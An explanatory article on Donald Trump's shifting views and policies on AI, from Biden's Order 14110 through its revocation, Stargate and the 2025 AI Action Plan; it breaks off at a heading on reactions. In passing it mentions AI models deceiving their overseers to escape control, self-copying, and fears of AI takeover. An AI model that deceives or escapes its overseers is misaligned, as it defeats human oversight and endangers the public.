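# Donald Trump on AI: from "scary" in 2024 to deregulation in 2025

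## Biden's AI order and Trump's warnings, 2023 to June 2024

Donald Trump, president of the United States from 2017 to 2021 and again since January 2025, has spoken of artificial intelligence (AI) both as a grave danger and as a race that America has to win. As a candidate in 2024 he called it scary, alarming and maybe the most dangerous thing there is. In 2025 he revoked the order on AI safety that his predecessor Joe Biden had signed, promoted a vast data-centre project and published a plan to speed AI up by removing rules. He may have changed his mind, or he may have held one view all along and emphasised different parts of it at different times. A simple change of mind doesn't fit the dates well, because Trump promised to cancel Biden's order in December 2023, two months before he called AI the most dangerous thing out there.

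### Order 14110

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly, and a later president can revoke it just as quickly by signing another. It can bind private companies only if an existing statute gives the government that power.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order required departments to act by deadlines ranging from 30 days to a year or more, but it only "encouraged" independent regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission, to do their part.

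Section 4.2 was the provision with the most force over companies. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Biden used it to have the Commerce Department require regular reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), uses in many fields, and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The definition was aimed at the coming frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. It gave examples of how such a model could be dangerous, such as by helping a non-expert make a biological or nuclear weapon, automating powerful cyberattacks, or escaping human control by deceiving the people in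 charge of it.

A company with a model of this kind had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the finished model's parameters, and how it protected both from theft. It also had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Until the government wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report whatever their own testers had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

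Commerce was to decide which models had to be reported. Until it did, Biden's order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or elementary calculations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would need about twelve days to reach 10^26. The 10^26 threshold was set with future models in mind. Even Llama 3 405B, the very large model that Meta was preparing in mid-2024, took well under half that much computing.

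All this was a duty to inform. Section 4.2 gave no official the power to stop a model whose test results looked bad.

Most of the remaining work fell to the government itself, so AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that writes technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidelines for safe development and red-team testing, and benchmarks for auditing what AI systems can do. The Energy Department was to build tools for checking whether a model's answers could help someone with a nuclear, chemical or biological threat. The White House budget office had 150 days to give agencies guidance on their own use of AI. Each agency would appoint a chief AI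 officer. Agencies using AI systems that affected people's rights or safety would have to meet minimum standards, such as giving notice that they were using AI, monitoring for discrimination, and letting people appeal adverse decisions to a human. Some of this built on Trump's first term, as the new AI officers' duties included those in Order 13960, which Trump had signed in December 2020 to promote trustworthy AI in government.

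Section 4.5, on synthetic content, bears most directly on what Trump would soon be saying. Synthetic content includes deepfakes, which are video, sound or images made with AI that convincingly show people saying or doing things they did not. Commerce had 240 days to survey the methods for detecting and labelling such material and for proving where a recording came from, and another 180 to turn the survey into guidance. The budget office then had 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their official material, so that the public could trust it. If every office had used all its time, this last step would have been due in June 2025, but Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

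### From Cedar Rapids to Fox Business

Trump promised to revoke Biden's AI order about a month after Biden issued it. In a speech in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on December 2, 2023, he said that on his first day back in office he would cancel the order and forbid the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens". Barton (2023), in *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*, called the speech meandering. The Washington Examiner, in *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, quoted the promise and reported Trump's reason, which was that Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, had used AI to censor political speech. The conservative site The Post Millennial, in *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden's executive order*, quoted more fully Trump's charge that Mayorkas had admitted to "weaponizing artificial intelligence to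 target American citizens for political speech".

This complaint is hard to match to the order. The safety provisions did not direct any agency to remove anyone's speech, and the order's principles included a promise to combat the chilling of First Amendment rights through the misuse of personal data. Biden did name disinformation among the harms of careless AI use, and a reader who distrusts the government may see the work on labelling fakes as the first step towards policing opinion. GZERO Media's *Will Donald Trump let AI companies run wild?* found it unclear what Trump was referring to, and could only point out that social media companies have long used AI to moderate what people post. Trump's stated objection was to censorship. In the promise itself, he did not complain that safety rules slow companies down or help China, or say that the dangers of AI were imaginary.

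Two months later he brought up those dangers unprompted. Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business had asked him about a central bank digital currency, an electronic form of the dollar that the Federal Reserve would issue. Trump replied that it was very dangerous because one day you might find no money in your account. He then turned to "the other thing", AI, and said it was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there of anything" because it had no real solution. The Hill reported the exchange in *Trump: AI ‘maybe the most dangerous thing out there’* on February 2, 2024, two days before the interview aired.

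As evidence, Trump told Bartiromo that somebody had been "ripping me off" with a video in which he appeared to give a speech for a product he would never endorse, and that nobody could tell the difference. The election gave him another reason to worry. In January, New Hampshire voters had received automated calls in what sounded like Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's primary. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Trump as saying, after describing the video, that "something has to be done about this, and it has to be done ...". He called it a tremendous security problem that "they better get working on right now". CoinDesk (2024) also reported his call for speed, and a remark that he would later expand at length: "You can get that into wars and other things."

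Trump did not say who "they" were, and he proposed no remedy in the passages these outlets quoted. Federal officials were already working on one under section 4.5 of the order he had promised to cancel. He may still have been sincere, since a person can fear deepfakes and also distrust a Democratic administration to decide what counts as fake. But from the start, he warned about AI while promising to cancel the order, and he had not offered to put anything in its place.

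### The Logan Paul interview

Trump next spoke at length about AI on *Impaulsive*, the podcast of YouTuber and professional wrestler Logan Paul, in an episode released on June 13, 2024. A little under six minutes of it was about AI. The conversation also covered aliens, cereal and chicken nuggets, according to *‘You’re fired!’* (Bedigan, 2024). *AI #69*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter, transcribes the AI passage almost word for word, leaving out some of the hosts' talk. News reports mostly quoted it in pieces and out of order, which hides how often Trump swung between fear and delight.

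Trump began by telling the hosts that AI was "a superpower" that anyone would want to be in on from the start, but that he also found it "very disconcerting". One of the hosts used the word "alarming", and Trump agreed. To explain his concern, he again cited the fake endorsement, saying that the voice was perfect and the lips would have fooled a lip reader.

Trump then turned to nuclear war, describing a fake president of the United States who announces that 13 nuclear missiles will land in some country in 12 minutes and 59 seconds. He had asked Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and has his own AI company, whether Russia or China could tell that this was not really the president. According to Trump, Musk said "there is no way". Trump continued that the other side would have to rely on a code, but with 12 minutes left they might launch a counterattack without checking it. "It's so dangerous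 in that way", he said, then added that in another way "it's so incredible", according to the Washington Examiner article *Trump says he used AI to rewrite one of his speeches*.

Trump had seen what he found incredible the week before in San Francisco, where he met "super geniuses" from the technology business who were all talking about AI. They showed him things he would not have thought possible and gave his campaign $12 million, which he said they probably would not have done four years earlier. He then returned to the faked advertisement, this time more amazed than angry: "Did I forget that I made that commercial?" News 13 noted that he gave no details of the advertisement, so it is uncertain whether this was the same fake he had described to Bartiromo.

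Trump then turned to policy. He said AI brings difficulty, but "it's going to happen", and if so "we have to take the lead over China". He said both countries need more electricity for this than anyone has needed before. China will do whatever it takes to produce it, he argued, whereas America has environmentalists "trying to hold us back". TIME corrected him in *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* (2024), noting that chips and skilled people had so far mattered more to AI developers than power, though Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said in April that energy could become the bottleneck.

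"But we have to be very careful with it", Trump went on. "We have to watch it." He told the hosts there are "those people that say it takes over" the human race, but he neither endorsed nor dismissed the idea. He said AI was really powerful stuff and added, "let's see how it all works out".

One of the hosts then asked what would happen when it became super AI. In Mowshowitz's transcript, Trump replied, "Then they'll have super AI. Super duper AI." Bedigan later applied the phrase to the program that rewrote Trump's speech, and Al-Sibai, in *AI Bros Terrified Singularity Will Hit While Trump Is President*, wrote that Trump had called "super-duper AI" alarming and scary. Neither account matches the transcript. Trump was answering the host's phrase with a bigger one, and he had said "alarming" and "scary" several minutes earlier, about deepfakes.

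Trump ended with a story about a speech rewritten with AI. He said "one of the top people" had offered to help with it, went "click, click, click", and about 15 seconds later showed him a text so beautiful that he decided to use it. The Hill's *Trump says one of his speeches was ‘rewritten with AI’* reports that he then changed the time to "literally minutes" and predicted that speechwriters would soon be gone. Asked what he had told his own speechwriter, he joked that he had fired him. He did not say which speech it was. Although this was the most positive story in the six minutes, he closed it with the words "a little bit scary". Biden's campaign posted the clip with the comment that Trump claimed AI wrote his speeches.

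### Could a deepfake set off a nuclear strike?

The missile story was the most specific danger Trump described. For a rival power to fire back in his scenario, its leaders would have to believe the video and keep believing it while their own satellites and radars, which watch for the heat and track of a launch, showed nothing. They would also have to fail to reach Washington or disbelieve its denial, and then choose to start a nuclear war rather than wait 13 minutes to see whether anything landed. Musk's reported answer addressed only the video. Mowshowitz thought 13 minutes was ample time to check the codes, the origin of the message and the physical facts several times over. He did not put the risk at zero, but the scenario did not worry him much. BGR, in *Trump Discovered That AI Can Rewrite His Speeches*, called the same fear "actually very reasonable".

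Past cases give some support to both. TIME recalled that in September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported five incoming missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report and chose to ignore it. A deepfake would do the most harm if it showed a president seeming to confirm such a false alarm. A nuclear state with few sensors would also have less evidence to check the video against. TIME also cited Khawaja Muhammad Asif, a Pakistani minister who believed a fake news story in December 2016 and directed a nuclear threat at Israel. He launched nothing, and writing the story had not required AI.

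Trump was too pessimistic when he said the problem had no solution. Perhaps nobody can prove that a good fake is false by looking at it, but a government can mark its genuine recordings so that others can verify them. A presidential announcement without the mark would then invite suspicion. Section 4.5 of Biden's order included this kind of authentication as its last step.

### How listeners heard him

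The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought the interview sounded as if someone had just shown Trump "a bunch of stuff for the first time". Mowshowitz agreed, but he was pleased with the result. He thought Trump took the threat of an AI takeover fully seriously and treated it as a normal thing to worry about. Mowshowitz wrote that Trump was telling the country to go ahead, but to be careful.

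Someone shared the clip online under a title suggesting that Trump himself saw a risk of AI taking over the human race. A commenter disagreed, pointing to the words "those people that say", and the poster changed the title. The commenter said it was hard to know what Trump believed, but had the impression that he was more interested in advancing AI than in opposing it out of concern for humanity.

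The commenter's argument is stronger. Mowshowitz's reading depends on Trump's tone, which is weak evidence because Trump calls so many things dangerous or incredible. Trump did not laugh off the takeover idea, but when the host pressed him on super AI a moment later, he answered only with a joke. In both February and June, the fear he voiced as his own was of deepfakes, especially deepfakes of himself.

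Trump's requests had also changed since February, when he wanted quick action against fakes. In June he asked specifically for more electricity and a lead over China, and on the dangers he asked only for care and watchfulness. Mowshowitz, though approving, noted that nobody in the passage had used the word "regulation". Trump was saying that the country must be careful with AI, but Mowshowitz presumed that many of the donors who gave the $12 million in San Francisco wanted to make sure it was not.

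## From the campaign to the first week in office, July 2024 to January 2025

Trump's promise to cancel Order 14110 became Republican policy on July 8, 2024, when the party adopted its platform. The chapter on the economy included two sentences on AI, between cryptocurrency and space travel. The Republican Party (2024) called Biden's order "dangerous" and pledged to repeal it because it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on how people develop the technology. The party said it would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

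Trump had complained of censorship in Cedar Rapids, but the party now put the harm to innovation first, as technology lobbyists had been doing since Biden signed the order. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order put complex burdens on small businesses and risked giving up America's lead to China. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who had advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI, told the magazine that scrapping it would "feel like going back to ground zero".

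Republican voters seem to have been more cautious about AI than their party's platform. In a late June poll by the AI Policy Institute, 75% of Republicans, and the same share of Democrats, preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. That wording favors caution, so the exact figure means little. But Broadband Breakfast's *GOP Base Remains Skeptical Toward AI* (2024) also found delegates at the party's Milwaukee convention who wanted Trump to take privacy, misinformation and the effects on workers seriously.

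### The dinner at Bedminster

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump on July 16 in their podcast episode about technology policy, *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024). Hetzner, in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reported three complaints against Biden, about taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. For Andreessen, the "final straw" was a proposed 25% annual tax on gains that investors had not yet cashed in.

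On AI, Andreessen said that Biden's officials were creating "an OPEC of AI", meaning a cartel of the few companies big enough to cope with the rules. He also said officials had told him they could classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government had done with physics in the nuclear era. Order 14110 contained no such provision, and its reporting requirements applied to models that few startups could afford to train. The two investors had a stronger argument about where such rules might lead, but they relied on their own account of a private meeting to support it.

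They had also spent three hours at dinner with Trump at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey, about ten days before. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* transcribes Horowitz's account of it. Horowitz said Trump's view was very simple: "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because the world would be very bad if China won. CryptoSlate's *Andreessen Horowitz founders break rank to endorse Trump* has slightly different wording, but it draws on the same podcast and so does not independently confirm the story.

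This is a supporter's secondhand report, and Horowitz had money at stake in AI policy.

Even so, Horowitz's account matches what Trump had told Logan Paul a month earlier. Horowitz also had little reason to invent the word "scary", since he was arguing that fears about AI were premature. He said government should regulate problems once they appear, and compared acting sooner to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that goes 500 miles an hour. He did not attribute this view to Trump.

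Techdirt, which is hostile to both investors, wrote that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner. In the exchange it transcribed, Andreessen said only that they had discussed the AI pledge with Trump and "confirmed all this". Trump had already promised the repeal seven months earlier. Andreessen later gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump political committee, according to TIME. Horowitz hedged his support. Fortune (2024) reported in October that he and his wife planned a "significant" donation to Kamala Harris, a friend who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate.

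### Predictions after the election

Trump won on November 5. Three days later, Goldman (2024) reported in *Think Donald Trump’s AI policy plans are predictable?* that experts agreed he would repeal Biden's executive order on AI. They were less sure whether he would keep the AI Safety Institute, a small federal body that tested advanced models. Adam Aft, a technology lawyer, thought it was among the things most likely to be cut, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, said it had many supporters inside and outside government.

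Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected less upheaval, Newsweek reported on November 17 (Boran, 2024, *What Will Trump's New Term Mean for A.I.?*). He thought the biggest difference, apart from the possible end of the order, would be on social issues, "stripping out anything that's seen as woke", with more continuity elsewhere. He also expected a harder push to build data centres and the power stations to run them.

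Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, went further, telling TIME after the election that he would not be surprised if Trump kept or even expanded the core national security provisions of Biden's order. This view had some basis in a report, relayed by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that the America First Policy Institute had drafted a replacement order with "industry-led" agencies to evaluate and secure AI models.

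Trump could do most of this without Congress. On November 21, Friedland wrote in *What a Second Trump Term Means for AI Policy* that the new Republican majorities in Congress were unlikely to revive much of Biden's AI agenda.

### January 20: the revocation

Within hours of taking office, Trump revoked Order 14110 through Order 14148, a general order cancelling more than 70 of Biden's orders and memoranda, which the Federal Register (2025) published as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The AI order is item (ggg), between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the preamble, Trump attacked diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

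The main immediate change was that companies no longer had to report to the government. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), developers of the most powerful models had to share details with the government until that Monday, though little is public about how these exchanges worked. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* explains that the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never issued a final version. Trump froze all unfinished rules that Monday, including a proposal to make American cloud companies report foreigners who used their computers to train large models.

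Much else survived, at least for the moment:

- Agencies had already published most of the reports and guidelines that Biden ordered, and anyone could go on using them.
- The AI Safety Institute kept working, because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers.
- The budget office's two memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI stayed in force until somebody revised them.
- A pilot programme giving researchers access to computing power could continue, though perhaps without taking on new projects.
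- Two orders that Biden had signed that January, on data centres and cybersecurity, remained intact, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025).

Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told reporters that the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* found that the repeal had "little substantive impact". Both assessments are right about the one-off tasks, but they understate the effect on the reporting duty, which was aimed at future models and so would have applied mostly after the repeal.

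### January 21: Stargate

The next afternoon, Trump announced Stargate at the White House, a private company that would build data centres for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. With him were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. Their companies and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, were the first shareholders. In SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners said they would start investing $100 billion immediately and intended to invest $500 billion over four years.

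Trump promised "$500 billion at least" and over 100,000 jobs "almost immediately", while Son called the $500 billion a goal. Son recalled that when he offered Trump $100 billion in December, Trump replied, "Oh, Masa, go for $200", according to the transcript in The American Presidency Project's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025). Son and Ellison both credited Trump with making the project possible. Ellison then mentioned that ten of its buildings were already under construction in Texas, so part of the project had begun under Biden.

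Trump offered to help "a lot through emergency declarations" and to make it easy for the companies to generate electricity at their own sites, but he did not offer federal money. He said he wanted to keep the technology in America because China was a competitor. On Logan Paul's podcast, he had also asked for electricity and a lead over China.

Trump did not repeat the fear he had voiced earlier. Son said that artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people in all areas, was coming "very, very soon", and that superintelligence would follow. Trump thanked him and said "Fantastic". He then asked Altman to explain how AI would help to cure diseases. Neither Trump nor his guests mentioned any risk.

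Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now ran a rival company while advising Trump, wrote on X that the partners did not have the money and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Musk had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the project. Altman replied that Musk was wrong and invited him to visit the first site. Construction there showed that work had started, but not whether the partners could raise the remaining hundreds of billions of dollars.

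A reporter also asked Trump whether he would rescind Biden's recent order opening federal land to data centres. Trump said no: "That sounds to me like it's something that I would like." He later revoked it in a new order on July 23, 2025, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records.

### January 23: Order 14179

Two days after the Stargate event, Trump signed an order that dealt only with AI, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It is little more than a page long.

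In section 1, which sets out the purpose, Trump said the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" to keep America's lead. Section 2 makes it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Section 3 uses a definition of AI from an existing statute.

Section 4 gave the three White House advisers for science, AI and national security 180 days, until July 22, 2025, to write an action plan for achieving that dominance.

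In section 5, Trump told the same advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under Order 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything the advisers found to be an obstacle to the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and to grant any available exemptions in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda, which contained the safeguards on the government's own AI. The change could matter a good deal to anyone dealing with a federal agency.

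Trump did not name the policies that were holding AI back, as Parvini (2025) noted for the Associated Press. He wrote in section 1 of Order 14179 that it "revokes certain existing AI policies", but no later section directly revokes anything. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) wrongly credited the order with revoking Biden's, which Trump had revoked three days earlier. Trump repeated the mistake in December 2025, when he wrote in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) that he had used Order 14179 to end his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

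### Did the reasons fit Biden's order?

"Paralyze" is hard to defend. Order 14110 demanded only information from developers, and many of the leading ones had already promised to share safety information voluntarily, yet the White House complained of "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI development. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale and an admirer of the new administration, declined to name anything harmful in the order when a reporter asked. He said it "had a lot in it", and that his company strongly agreed with some parts.

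Critics had a reasonable complaint about the method. Some Republicans in Congress considered Biden's use of the Defense Production Act a misuse of the law. Thierer argued in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden had politicised the issue by acting alone and so derailed bipartisan work on legislation.

The charge of ideological bias has more basis in the text. Biden had told agencies to guard against AI that deepened existing inequities or discriminated in new ways, and a conservative could fairly object to that as a political programme. But he had not told companies what political views their chatbots should express. Anderljung had correctly expected the sharpest break to come on this issue.

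Neither Order 14179 nor the fact sheet mentions competition with China. Both refer only to American leadership and dominance. Trump and his supporters did make the argument about China aloud. Andreessen had warned the previous summer against hamstringing American companies "while China lights up on this". Biden's reporting duty applied to companies under American jurisdiction and not to their Chinese rivals, so any burden fell only on the former, but its size is unclear. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told TIME that a company could build safeguards against misuse with one engineer working for a month or two, though he was a committed advocate of safety rules and his estimate covered only one kind of safeguard. The repeal also left the government without the planned reports on foreigners training large models on American computers, which might have helped it to watch China.

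Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who helped shape Biden's approach, called the revocation a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement". Supporters could answer that the replacement was due in July. The Council on Foreign Relations thought Trump might keep the parts of Biden's programme that helped American leadership and cut the rest.

Order 14179 does not mention deepfakes, accidental war or AI escaping human control, the dangers Trump had named in 2024. It mentions national security only as something that American dominance would serve. These omissions are weak evidence that he had stopped worrying, because the order is short and a belief that "we absolutely have to win" would have led to much the same text. But he could have kept the safety reports while removing the language about equity, as Hammond had thought possible. He could also have kept the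 unfinished work on authenticating official recordings, since deepfakes were the danger he had described most often. Order 14179 does not replace that work.

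## The AI Action Plan and the dispute over state laws, February to December 2025

At an international summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance gave the first full statement of the administration's case for deregulation, meaning the removal or blocking of government requirements on those who build or use AI. He told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which was the theme of the first such summit in 2023.

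Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) contains the full speech. Vance promised that American AI would remain the world's standard, be free of ideological bias, and make workers more productive but "never replace human beings". He mainly warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

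Vance also said that the people demanding safety rules most loudly were very often companies that already led the market, so politicians should check whether a proposed rule would help the public or only the market leaders. Andreessen had made much the same charge when he spoke of an AI cartel. That check is sensible for any rule, but Vance did not name a safety rule that had helped only the market leaders. His example of a law that hurts small firms was the European Union's privacy regulation. Large companies can also profit from the removal of rules.

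Vance acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. Near the end of his speech, he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette and said that AI, like such weapons, was dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool for liberty in the right ones. The wrong hands meant authoritarian governments, and he promised to keep American chips and AI from them. He added that he was not dismissing all safety concerns, "but focus matters".

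Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement. American business groups and free-market think tanks liked the speech. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called the move away from safety "a much-needed paradigm shift". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of European caution.

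### The Take It Down Act

On May 19, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which put new duties on technology companies. Congress had passed it almost unanimously, and his wife Melania, who had campaigned for it, was beside him at the signing.

The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the images are real or deepfakes. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove, among other things, that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image is not a matter of public concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

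Websites and apps that host users' content had until May 19, 2026 to set up a way for victims to report images. Once a platform receives a valid report, it has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, enforces these requirements. The Congressional Research Service noted that the criminal provisions cover both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal provisions mention only the first, so a court might decide that platforms need not remove deepfakes. But the act also defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which supports the opposite reading.

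At the signing Trump again spoke of deepfakes of himself: "I have them all the time, but nobody does anything." He had asked Pam Bondi, the attorney general, for help, and she had told him she was too busy and he would survive, according to the transcript in Rev's *Trump Signs Take It Down Act*. The new law deals with a serious harm but would do little about the ones Trump had described. It does not cover the cases that had come up in 2024, which were a fake endorsement, a faked call from a candidate and a false announcement of a missile launch, because none of these is an intimate image.

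It also raised the problem of censorship, Trump's original complaint against Biden's order. Platforms are protected from lawsuits if they remove a lawful image in good faith but risk a penalty if they leave an unlawful one up, so a cautious company will delete when in doubt. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, found few safeguards against false requests. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, predicted trouble for any service that hosts other people's content. Trump made light of such objections, telling his guests that opponents had cited "any amendment they could make up".

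So Trump would accept rules on AI when he could point to the victims. This is close to Horowitz's recommendation the year before to regulate problems once they appear.

### What the AI Action Plan recommends

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23, one day after the deadline in Order 14179. Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, his secretary of state and national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race.

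The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its more than 90 proposed actions all appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* notes that the plan is not an executive order. Nothing in it binds a company. Even items that begin with "require" or "mandate" take effect only when an agency writes a rule, changes the terms of a grant or signs a contract.

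Much of the plan's deregulation consists of looking for rules to remove. The White House science office would ask businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI, and the budget office would work with every agency to revise or repeal them. The FTC would review investigations begun under Biden and try to change past settlements that "unduly burden AI innovation". The National Institute of Standards and Technology would delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

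Much of this is a search, which reflects how few federal rules aimed at AI developers remained once Order 14110 was gone. In its section on red tape, the AI Action Plan says only that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This charge is more defensible than Trump's later one that Biden had tried to paralyse the industry, because it concerns what might have come next.

The infrastructure pillar would probably change more in practice. Agencies would exempt many data centres from detailed environmental review, offer federal land for them and their power stations, and keep existing power plants from closing early. Abroad, the government would help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and software to allies, while tightening controls on the chips and chip-making equipment that reach China. The White House also wanted to explore using location checks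 built into advanced chips to detect smuggling.

### The parts about danger

The plan also addresses several of the risks that Biden's order had dealt with. Its full text, which AGORA reproduces, acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds risky military research, would lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on controlling AI systems, and on making them harder to trick. The plan's stated reason is that the armed forces cannot make full use of a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. The plan does not mention AI taking over, but this research would be useful against that danger too.

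Another section, on national security, says the most powerful models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The White House wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test for this "in partnership with" the models' developers. The centre was the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had renamed in June, so it had survived, as Thierer had thought it might. Companies can decline to cooperate under the plan, whereas Biden's order required them to hand over their own test results.

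The proposal on biology is stricter. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a malicious customer might use AI to design a dangerous sequence and then order it. The White House recommended that every institution with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, and it wanted to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The requirement would still not stop a buyer without federal funding from using a supplier that does not screen.

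On deepfakes, the plan credits the Take It Down Act and calls for further action against faked evidence in court. The standards institute would consider turning its existing programme for testing deepfake detectors into a formal guideline, with a voluntary benchmark. The Justice Department would suggest that agencies that hold hearings explore adopting a standard for suspected fakes, modelled on one that a committee on the federal rules of evidence was considering. These steps are modest, and none deals with authenticating a president's announcements.

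The AI Action Plan is less consistent about jobs. Its introduction promises that AI will complement Americans' work rather than "replacing it", but the plan later recommends federal money to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, and a research hub to study how many do.

### Trump's speech and three orders

Trump presented the plan that afternoon to an audience of technology executives and investors in Washington. His speech, transcribed in Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*, lasted over 50 minutes and digressed into tariffs, coal and women's sports. He disliked the name "artificial intelligence", saying "I don't like anything that's artificial", and asked somebody to change it because AI was really "pure genius".

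Trump's main reason for the plan was competition. He said America had started the AI race and would win it, so that American children would not live on a planet controlled by the algorithms of America's adversaries. He thought the country was already far ahead of China.

In what sounds like a prepared passage, Trump did say that AI brought the potential "for peril as well as for progress". But he said its daunting power was all the more reason for America to develop AI "first and best", and no reason to retreat. Later he said that the greatest threat of all was to forfeit the race. Horowitz had reported the same reasoning from the dinner at Bedminster. In 2024 Trump had described particular disasters, but in this speech he did not say what the peril was.

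Trump did not reject all regulation. He called AI a "beautiful baby" and said politicians must not stop it with "foolish rules and even stupid rules". He then added that he did want rules, provided they were "more brilliant than even the technology itself", but gave no example.

Trump was more specific about copyright, which the plan does not address. He argued that a person who reads a book gains knowledge without breaking the law, and that an AI company likewise could not pay for every article used to train its models. He said that China does not pay and that America had to follow the same rules. He accepted that AI must not copy or plagiarise. Authors and publishers were then suing AI companies for training models on their work, and whether training resembles reading a book was a large part of the dispute.

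After the speech he signed three executive orders:

- The first speeds up federal permits for large data centres and the power supplies they need.
- The second tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Trump called it a ban on "woke" AI.
- The third sets up a programme to promote exports of American AI, from chips to software.

Unlike the plan, these orders bind federal agencies. They do not directly bind companies, but the second order could influence them considerably. A developer that wants government contracts may not find it worthwhile to build a separate model for the government. Officials would then judge which answers are neutral and have some power over the answers the public gets. In Cedar Rapids, Trump had warned of government control over speech, but he presented the second order as a defence against it. Supporters can reply that the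 government is entitled to choose what it buys.

### Reactions to the plan

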